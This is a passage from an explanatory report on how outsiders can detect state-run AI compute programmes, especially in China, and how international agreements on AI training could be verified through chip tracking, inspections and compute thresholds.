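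The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, relies partly on publicly funded machines. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research, and national security is among the mission's stated aims. Outsiders know the programme exists because the government announced it, but they would find it much harder to learn how the department divides the machines between weapons research and ordinary science.

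There seems to be no public case of a state taking over a company's accelerators to train a frontier model, but governments have legal powers that might allow it. The American Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, and China's 2010 law on national defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property. If a state used such powers on a fleet like Meta's, the buildings and chips would look the same, but outsiders might notice a fall in advertising revenue, cloud customers losing capacity, or well-known researchers no longer publishing.

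In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A gap in publications is weaker evidence of a secret programme in AI, because companies already keep their methods secret from competitors.

### China's national computing network

China's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" project shows how mixed a publicly backed system can be. The government launched it in February 2022 to move data processing from the richer east to western regions with plentiful renewable energy and cooler air, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The plan has eight regional hubs and ten data-centre clusters. By June 2024, direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion).

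The investors include three state-owned telecom operators and several banks, but also Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, the appliance maker Midea and Amazon's cloud business. So an observer who finds a data centre in one of the clusters can't assume that the state decides what it computes. Even state ownership of the operator is weak evidence of a national AI programme, since the telecom operators are China's main providers of ordinary data centres.

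Hanso's examples of the network's work are modest. They include a system in Changsha that checks the hygiene of street vendors selling rice noodles and a DeepSeek model that Qingyang's city government uses for public services. He adds that the network might serve military AI, but his evidence is a Chinese article about what generative AI could do in combat. The network may well have military users, but the article does not identify any.

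Engineers would also struggle to use the whole network as one computer. A private line carrying 1 gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month. One set of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 is 1.34 terabytes, so sending it over that line would take:

1.34 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits / 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 10,700 seconds

That is almost three hours, and ordinary training needs such an exchange at every step. Even on a line ten times as fast, each exchange would take 18 minutes. A frontier run would have to stay inside one cluster or use far better connections between a few clusters.

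Anyone who judged the national effort by its buildings would overestimate it, because much of the space is empty. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that operators use only 34–41% of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Many centres in western China also mainly store data, which Chinese analysts call "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

### Who owns the accelerators

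Sales records cover far more chips than any list of buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, starts from the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered and attributes them to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chinese companies had just over 5%, or about 1 million.

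These groups account for roughly 15 million of the 20 million. Epoch AI assigns part of the remainder to xAI and to specialist cloud companies, and puts a significant minority under "Other". Many ordinary businesses buy too few accelerators for the researchers to track separately, so an owner in that category is not necessarily secretive.

A very large training project could still be smaller than the margin of error in estimates of AI computing capacity. Matching GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, or 1.6% of the world total. Epoch AI's estimate of Google's TPU capacity alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread more than four times the size of that project.

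Because the database tracks chip ownership, it also can't show what the chips compute. Its "China" category covers chips sold to companies based in mainland China, and Epoch AI warns that this does not mean government ownership. If the Chinese state rented or commandeered some of those chips, the total for China would stay the same. The category excludes both smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

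### How many chips smugglers brought to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) separately estimates the computing capacity smuggled into China through the end of 2025, giving a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total. At the top of the range, smugglers would have brought in more capacity than China bought legally or made itself.

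Epoch AI combined two estimates, one of which starts from chips that left legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 282,000 H100s, that smugglers allegedly diverted or that have gone missing. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that capacity. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites covered only about 86,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing GPUs, about 50,000, went to China.

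To estimate total smuggling from known cases, the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. Their median guess is 25%, within a range of 10% to 80%. The same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%, so the total depends more on this guess than on any single case. Their median estimate of the total is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China. The researchers multiply the estimated number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by each vendor's estimated annual sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips). After allowing for chips that bypass these vendors, they get a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates overlap, but the evidence for both probably includes some of the same chips, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

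Large-scale smuggling almost certainly happened, but most of the evidence traces the chips only as far as a broker. One known order, worth $120 million, was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, and it was big enough that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so an ordinary company has no reason to hide such a purchase from its own government. Smuggled H100s in a Chinese data centre would be evidence that somebody broke American law, but little evidence that the state was running the project.

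Some Chinese developers can rent chips abroad instead of importing them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore counts both the chips inside the country and those that China can rent abroad. Neither of Epoch AI's estimates includes rented chips.

### What China's 1,882 exaflops measure

In April 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that the country had reached 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power. That is more than 6,000 times the computing power of the Chinese machines in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, according to a South China Morning Post report republished by The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The report acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, although its headline suggests a vast hidden reserve.

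Numerical precision explains part of the gap. The TOP500 tests machines with 64-bit numbers, while the ministry measures performance at a lower precision meant for AI. A hall with 1,000 H100s has a peak of about 1 exaflop with 16-bit numbers but 0.07 exaflops with 64-bit numbers.

Converted to double precision, the national figure would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops, according to the report. That is still at least 400 times what the ranking showed. But the conversion is generous, because it divides by 8 to 16 and some AI chips lose much more speed than that in double precision, so the result doesn't mean that China could run nuclear or climate simulations at 120 exaflops.

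Most of the remaining gap comes from what the two totals include. The ministry adds up capacity across the country. The TOP500 lists single machines whose owners choose to submit them, and most cloud companies don't, as Tech Wire Asia notes. China had also stopped submitting its most advanced machines. LineShine's entry in June alone raised the Chinese total in the ranking from roughly 0.3 exaflops to 2.5, which cut the ratio from more than 6,000 to about 750. The ranking also uses measured speeds, while national totals normally add up theoretical peaks. LineShine reached 80% of its peak in the test.

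A rough conversion makes the ministry's figure look less mysterious. If it refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals:

1,882 × 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.9 million H100s

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a little over 1.1 million bought legally or made domestically and about 660,000 smuggled in. The two results may be close by chance. The ministry's figure is a few months later and may include older or weaker chips that Epoch AI does not track, and the ministry may have used a different numerical precision. But the figure can be explained without a secret stock of chips thousands of times larger than outsiders had thought.

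Chinese figures are also hard to compare with one another. Song (2026), in *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reached 1.882 Million PFlops*, gives the same total in petaflops, which are a thousand times smaller than exaflops, so the number looks far bigger. An earlier official total was 268 exaflops in September 2024, measured with 32-bit numbers. Dividing the newer total by the earlier one would suggest sevenfold growth in about a year and a half, but much of the increase could come from the change in precision.

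Hanso's regional figures have the same problem. The amounts he lists for eight provinces, cities and clusters by the end of 2024 add up to about 278 exaflops. That is more than the national total from a few months earlier, even though it excludes Beijing and Shanghai. Construction in those months may explain part of the excess. The local governments probably also measured capacity at different precisions, since Ningxia's figure is for 16-bit numbers and most of the others have no precision label.

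None of these totals separates a chatbot company's chips from the army's. Even a perfect national figure would only give an upper limit on the domestic computing power a programme could use.

### Tender documents

Public buyers in China often have to describe what they want and why, so their tenders can link particular chips to a named user. C4ADS, a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its paper *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million. Some were buried in long orders for other equipment, and regional resellers without an established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sale.

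The documents give the strongest evidence about who wanted the hardware. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the ministry that announced the 1,882 exaflops, awarded a contract for four A100s to run a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but no supplier had yet won the contract.

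The contracts are much weaker evidence of military use. C4ADS is concerned about Shanghai Maritime University because the university has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer. That link justifies questions, but remote-controlled cranes are a plausible project for a maritime university. In another contract, Minzu University, which serves ethnic minorities, bought a facial-recognition server for a "smart classroom". Concern is reasonable given China's record of surveillance of minorities, but the contract does not show how the university uses the server.

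The quantities are also tiny. If all 56 chips were H100s in one cluster at 40% utilisation, they could do about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, less than 1% of the estimate for GPT-4. C4ADS found proof of access to restricted chips, but not of a large training project. A secret programme would probably avoid public tenders, so searching them mostly finds buyers who make little effort to hide. Journalists can sometimes get further by following the suppliers. CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Wire China into how Nvidia's Chinese partners supplied organisations linked to the military.

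#### Data centres in Xinjiang

Bloomberg used similar documents on a much larger scale in July 2025. Its reporters examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts, mainly in Xinjiang. If the chips were H100s and one developer could use them together, they could do about a third of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute in 90 days.

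The documents showed what the builders said they wanted, but not whether the chips had arrived or who would use them. A developer may have named Nvidia's best chips to win approval, then installed fewer of them or none.

Hanso adds a clearer link to the state. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation with its own towns, companies and militia, is responsible for 37 data centres in the region and has ten more under construction. One project, in the city of Shuanghe, has a budget of 2.3 billion yuan and a planned capacity of 5 exaflops.

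That capacity would take about 5,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, but about 75,000 if it refers to 32-bit numbers. The buyers in C4ADS's contracts paid an average of about 213,000 yuan per chip, so the budget of 2.3 billion yuan would buy fewer than 11,000 chips even if the building and electrical equipment were free. The 16-bit reading is therefore far more plausible. A site with 5,000 H100s would be too large to hide easily, but far too small to train a leading model of 2026 in a reasonable time.

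The corps' involvement is good evidence that the state controls the buildings, but weaker evidence of a national AI programme, because the corps also runs ordinary businesses and Hanso describes plans to sell computing services to Central Asia.

### Sixteen chips at Chang Guang

A military use of AI can need very little hardware. Chang Guang Satellite Technology operates Jilin-1, China's largest commercial satellite constellation. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company, describes five models for analysing the satellites' photographs, with between 22 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The models were trained on 15 million images at 0.75 metres per pixel. They can help classify scenes, find objects and detect changes between two pictures of the same place.

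The company's researchers trained the models over 150 days on 16 Nvidia A800s. Each A800 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the total would be:

16 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 12,960,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

That is about an eight-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. The chips equal about five H100s and, with their servers, would draw roughly 11 kilowatts, a tenth of what one modern AI rack uses. Such a cluster would not stand out in satellite photographs or electricity records. It would also be far below the 12 million TPP that the American data-centre rule allows.

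The company's own publications revealed the military connection. The paper lists national security surveillance as one of the uses of Jilin-1. In a stock-exchange filing, Chang Guang described its technology as part of a global database of "key military targets". CNBC reported on the filing in December 2026, after the private intelligence firm Tesari shared its documents. Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases* covers the findings at length.

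Mint's headline overstates what the documents prove. Chang Guang built the TEE-01B satellite, which official Chinese announcements said was for land surveys, disaster monitoring and mapping, according to Kharon. In April 2026, the Financial Times reported on leaked Iranian documents showing that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had acquired the satellite and used it to watch American bases. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* points out that CNBC did not show that this satellite used any AI. The models run on the ground, and buying a satellite does not automatically include them. Business Today says it is unclear whether anyone used CGEarthEye on the images from the strikes of March 2026. China's foreign ministry denies any link between Chinese commercial satellites and the strikes.

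The origin of the chips is uncertain too. Until late October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell A800s to commercial customers in China, but not to military ones. The US government then told Nvidia that the new licence requirement applied to that chip immediately. The training images cover every quarter of 2023, so the researchers probably trained on the full collection after the change, but they could have used chips the company bought earlier.

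The same company shows how a military user can share a commercial cloud. According to Mint, Jilin-1's data is processed in a data centre mostly owned by the Beijing cloud company CapitalOnline. CapitalOnline operates more than 20,000 GPUs, about 90% of them from Nvidia. An outsider who studied CapitalOnline's buildings would see an ordinary cloud business, and no public information shows how many of its GPUs process satellite images.

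### The Beijing command centre

Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and take a large, secretive military site for part of an AI programme. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on satellite images and interviews with American officials, that China was building a military command centre of about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres) south-west of Beijing. The officials believed it would include bunkers to protect China's leaders in a nuclear war. Some people have since speculated that the site also contains a hidden AI campus.

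No public evidence supports the claim that the complex is a national AI project. It has the size, secrecy and state ownership one might expect of such a project, but it has them because it is a command centre. Generators and cooling plant would not be enough to show that it was an AI project, since a wartime headquarters also needs reliable power and computers for communications. More convincing signs would be cooling capacity far beyond the needs of a headquarters, a new power supply of 100 megawatts or more, or deliveries of thousands of accelerators.

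The builders could put all of this underground, but the computers' heat would still have to leave the site. If believers treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, nothing could count against their theory. An AI campus there is possible, as it is at many other military sites, but nobody has publicly given a reason to think it likely.

### What informants can add

People inside a project may know who gives the orders and what the machines compute, which can't be learned from photographs or chip counts. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer (an official who recruits and meets informants), argues that human sources will become more important as AI develops. He writes about what intelligence services should do rather than what they are doing now.

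Mulligan thinks that many case officers would not recognise valuable information about AI if they heard it. They know to report a remark about terrorism or the Chinese military, but might ignore one about the machines that make advanced chips. He proposes basic AI training for all of them, including on military uses of AI and evasion of export controls. He also expects some AI researchers to be unusual recruits. A researcher who fears that AI could get out of control may care little about which country wins, and may talk to whoever seems most likely to handle it safely.

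AI also makes it easier to lie. An informant could give a language model his colleagues' names, his organisation's structure and his own past reports, and ask for a plausible new story. He could add forged documents and photographs, which used to require an intelligence agency's help. Mulligan mentions a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field. Meeting an informant is also becoming riskier, because security services can use AI to search camera footage for suspicious encounters.

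Past weapons programmes show that outsiders' assessments can depend heavily on one person's account. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological-weapons effort inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian medical work. Western governments badly underestimated it until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball caused the opposite error by telling German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories. American officials repeated the claim before the 2003 invasion. Inspectors found no such laboratories, and he later admitted that he had lied.

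### Missing a programme and inventing one

A government that misses a rival's AI programme could face new military or cyber capabilities without warning. A government that wrongly concludes a rival has one might start its own in response, impose sanctions on innocent companies, or convince the rival that it needs a programme. Analysts can't reduce both risks just by changing how suspicious they are, because more suspicion means fewer missed programmes but more false alarms.

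Suppose that 10 of a country's 1,000 large AI sites serve a secret national programme. Analysts look for a clue, such as an obscure supplier, that is present at 80% of programme sites and 20% of ordinary ones. They will find it at 8 programme sites and 198 others:

8 / (8 + 198) ≈ 4%

Whether 4% is enough to act on depends on the costs. If p is the probability that a site serves the programme, acting makes sense when:

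p × cost of missing it > (1 − p) × cost of a false accusation

A government that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false accusation should act when p is above 10%, so at 4% it should keep looking. The threshold would be lower for a minor response, such as ordering another photograph, and much higher for an attack.

A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 14%, but repeated reporting can easily be mistaken for a second clue. Mint, Tom's Hardware and Business Today all covered Chang Guang's chips and the Iranian satellite, and all three relied on CNBC's report for the link between the two.

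## What can monitoring do when purpose is invisible from outside?

States that distrust each other have sometimes agreed to let inspectors into industries with both civil and military uses. They did this for uranium and industrial chemicals but not for biology, and researchers have drawn on all three cases to design checks for AI. Inspectors could probably learn to verify large training runs that a developer declares, but undeclared chips are a harder problem. By December 2026, the United States and China had not announced any inspections.

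### Weighing uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise this share to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for bombs. The same machines can do both, so an inspector can't tell from a centrifuge which use its owner intends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not forbid enrichment, but it requires member states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they divert no nuclear material to weapons.

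The inspectors keep accounts of the material, much as an auditor does with cash:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

An enrichment plant that is empty at the start and end of the year might receive 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235. It ships 10 tonnes enriched to 4.5%, containing 450 kilograms of uranium-235, and 90 tonnes of depleted uranium, which should contain the other 261 kilograms, or 0.29%. If inspectors sample the depleted uranium and measure only 0.26%, it contains 234 kilograms, and 27 kilograms are missing. The IAEA assumes that a state might be able to make a first bomb from 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

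The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 0.2% at an enrichment plant. That is 1.4 kilograms in this example but about 70 kilograms at a plant that takes in 5,000 tonnes a year, so inspectors who relied on accounts alone could miss enough material for a bomb. They therefore also seal containers, install cameras, visit centrifuge halls unannounced and wipe surfaces to collect uranium particles. In January 2023, samples from Iran's Fordow plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared a level of 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations.

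Accelerators are easier to count than uranium because they are solid objects that a manufacturer can give serial numbers. But like centrifuges, they are the equipment rather than the material, and their product is a file. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes, which an engineer could carry out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. Training leaves no residue in the data hall for an inspector to swab, and the chips hold no trace of the run unless someone has set them up to record it.

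### Tonnes of ink solvent

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and defines them by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities that fit that use. This wording covers chlorine, which cities put in drinking water, as well as poisons that nobody has invented yet.

Inspectors could not examine the intentions of every chemical company, so the treaty also lists chemicals and sets limits by weight. Thiodiglycol, for example, is both an ink solvent and an ingredient of mustard gas. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 1 tonne of it a year, and plants that make more than 10 tonnes are open to routine inspection. For phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total of sarin and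 the other most dangerous agents.

AI proposals with a compute threshold have much the same structure. They set an amount of compute above which someone must investigate, and leave the investigators to judge its purpose. American export rules also combine performance limits with tests of the buyer's intentions, but they don't use international inspectors.

The comparison is weaker for sampling. The treaty's inspectors can analyse a sample with software that reports only matches with listed chemicals, so they can rule out sarin without learning the recipe for the ink. The equivalent sample from a training run is the developer's code, data and parameters, which are themselves the trade secret.

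Any member of the convention can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspected site in another member state. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A member that demands one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it loses credibility if inspectors find nothing. A similar right in an AI agreement could go unused.

### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents according to their purpose, but it has no inspections to check compliance. The Soviet Union ran a hidden weapons programme, Biopreparat, while it was a party to the convention. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

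Limits by weight would have helped much less with biological agents than they do with chemicals, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days. A finished AI model is similar, since one stolen copy can become a thousand. But training a leading model from scratch still takes a very large machine running for months. Monitoring is therefore most likely to work before the model exists, and most of the AI proposals concentrate on training hardware.

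### What the AI proposals would make visible

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a monitoring scheme that later researchers have developed. Governments would track chips from the factory, the chips would occasionally save a record of what they were computing, and inspectors would compare those records with developers' declared training runs.

| What becomes observable | Main methods | Main weakness |
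|---|---|---|
| Chip production and location | Factory inspections, a chip registry, signals from the chips | Chips made before tracking began |
| Declared sites | Visits, chip counts, cameras | A count does not show what the chips compute |
| Declared computations | Rerunning samples, sensors, records inside the chips | Exposes secrets, and most of the technology is unfinished |
| Undeclared sites | Satellites, electricity records, informants | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

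Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because few companies make advanced chips, secret data centres may be hard to find, and several small sites could share one training run. Inspectors could start by counting the chips in declared sites and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, chips might report their location by answering messages from servers around the world. A chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, since another device could then reply in its place.

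*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the permission they need. A state can use satellites, customs records, financial intelligence and informants without the other side's consent. It needs consent to enter data centres, chip factories and AI companies, and it needs the chip makers' help to build monitoring into the hardware. The paper also suggests that a state might escape the methods that need no consent by putting a data centre underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, or placing the computers inside a power station so that no grid record shows the load.

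Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays people who report financial crime as evidence that insiders can expose what outsiders miss. In 2016, information from three whistleblowers led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch over its misuse of customers' money, and the three received $83 million. The American government wanted these reports and protected the programme, but a state hiding its own AI project would try to stop employees from reporting it. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors interview staff regularly and in person.

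*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to provide meaningful evidence even if the others fail. The three layers that rely on people could start fairly soon. The three technical layers could probably be evaded until engineers solve a long list of problems, including how to make equipment that neither side can secretly alter.

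Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and seven included a registry of chip locations. One of the eight, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues (2025), also includes cryptographic proof of training, inspections of chip factories and challenge inspections. Only three of the eight include rerunning declared work, although that is one of the few checks that would show what the chips had computed.

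### Rerunning part of a training run

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a language model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days. A check based on Shavit's idea could work as follows:

1. During training, the developer keeps the code, the order of the training data and the random numbers that the software used. It also saves a copy of the model's parameters every hour.
2. The developer sends the inspector a hash of each file as it is saved. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal what is in it.
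3. After the run, the inspector picks some of the hours at random.
4. The developer brings the files for those hours to a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them.
5. The inspector confirms that the files match their hashes, loads the parameters from the start of an hour, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the parameters saved at the end of that hour.

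The two results will differ slightly because accelerators do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. The sides therefore have to agree in advance on how much difference to tolerate.

Ninety days contain 2,160 hours. If the developer invented the records for 5% of them and the inspector checks 60, the chance of catching at least one false hour is about:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

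Checking 60 hours takes 600,000 chip-hours, less than 3% of the original run. A trusted data centre with 1,000 H100s could finish in 25 days. But if only 1% of the hours were false, the same check would have just a 45% chance of catching the developer. The hourly copies would also need a lot of storage, more than 8,600 terabytes for a model with 2 trillion parameters.

A perfect rerun proves only that the declared training happened. The developer could have trained something else as well, so the inspector also has to account for the chips' time, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The site had 21.6 million chip-hours available. If verified work explains 20 million, then 1.6 million are left over, and at 40% utilisation these could have supplied:

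1,600,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The inspector could accept this gap under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP it would be large enough to hide a violation.

A developer could also cheat by declaring deliberately slow software. If the declared code takes 100 hours but better code does the same work in 60, the developer can secretly run the better code and use the chips for something else in the remaining 40. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to estimate the best utilisation a workload can reach and the power it should draw, and to compare both with readings from the site. They list this as an unsolved problem, along with code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

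Rerunning a data centre's code would answer some questions that power and network readings do not. An inspector who reran the code for Meta's GEM would know that it trains an advertising model. But an inspector could confirm every step of a language model's training and still not know whether the owner meant it for schoolchildren or for an army.

### The price in secrets

Inspections reveal some of the inspected side's secrets, and past negotiators often disagreed about how much exposure was acceptable. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection could also be used for spying. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

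Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses an enemy could use. With AI, a list of data centres could help a rival choose targets. Rerunning training exposes methods worth billions of dollars to competitors, and a leaked copy of the parameters would hand over the whole model. Daley adds that better analysis increases this exposure, because AI tools that detect more violations from the same power readings could also extract more about the design of a compliant model.

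Scher and Thiergart describe one of several ideas for reducing the exposure, a secure processor beside the chip that would compare the chip's memory with the declared workload and pass on only the result. They estimated in 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that technicians could add it to existing chips. Both sides would still have to trust the device. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust hardware from an American supplier.

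Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. A joint office would compare the declarations with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Each country would have advance warning of what the other was building. The deal could suit both if neither expects a small lead to last, but a country that expects its lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join.

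### How thresholds change the task

Four proposals from 2025 specify how much computing should come under control: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten list the proposals' thresholds.

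| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Hardware monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not specified | not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s |

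The proposed bans set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 would have been illegal under the two stricter proposals and would have needed a licence under the others. GPT-6 Astra is just below the 10²⁷ limit. However, Aguirre would also ban machines faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the reported 100,000 GPUs at Abilene would exceed that speed.

At the lowest thresholds, 16 H100s for hardware and 10²² FLOP for training, monitoring would reach many ordinary users. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 20 kilowatts and would fit in a university basement. At 40% utilisation, they would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP. Even so, the hardware threshold would miss the smaller cluster at the satellite company Chang Guang, although its training probably exceeded the FLOP threshold.

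The danger of a hidden site also depends on the threshold chosen. The next table shows how long hidden H100s would take to break each ban at 40% utilisation.

| Hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A site with 1,000 H100s is hard to recognise from above. In a month, it could break a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though it would be too slow to break one set at 10²⁷ FLOP.

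### Will hidden chips defeat an agreement?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips out of unmonitored ones, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical as thresholds fall. Inspectors can switch off the power at a monitored site whether it holds 100 chips or 100,000, but they have to search more ordinary buildings as the hidden sites they are looking for get smaller. Thresholds would probably have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

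The IAEA had a comparable failure in Iraq. During the 1980s, its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere on enriching uranium for a bomb. The agency learned the extent of this work only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 it introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and more information, but only in states that accept it. The IAEA also regularly uses satellite images to check what governments report, according to Wasil and colleagues.

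Supporters of chip tracking answer that a country can only hide chips it has obtained. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip. If governments tracked them all, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, and any chips they missed would slowly break down and go out of date.

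That first search is a serious difficulty, however. The paper's rough upper limit for a hidden cluster is about a million chips, because sales records leave that many without a known owner. A million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. Any hidden cluster would probably be far smaller, but sales records cannot rule out a dangerous one. Tracking would also have to include Chinese factories, since they make Huawei's Ascend chips.

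Baker and colleagues rely on six layers of monitoring. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, a violation would escape all six only once in 64 attempts. Detection would be less likely at a hidden site. Inspectors can't attach sensors to chips they haven't found, and whistleblower programmes and interviews could both fail if the team were small and loyal.

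The disagreement is partly about the size of project being monitored. Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens as the number of chips needed falls to hundreds. Chip tracking and several layers of evidence might well be enough at the higher thresholds, but nobody has shown how a government could find all the hidden sites that matter at 10²⁴ FLOP.

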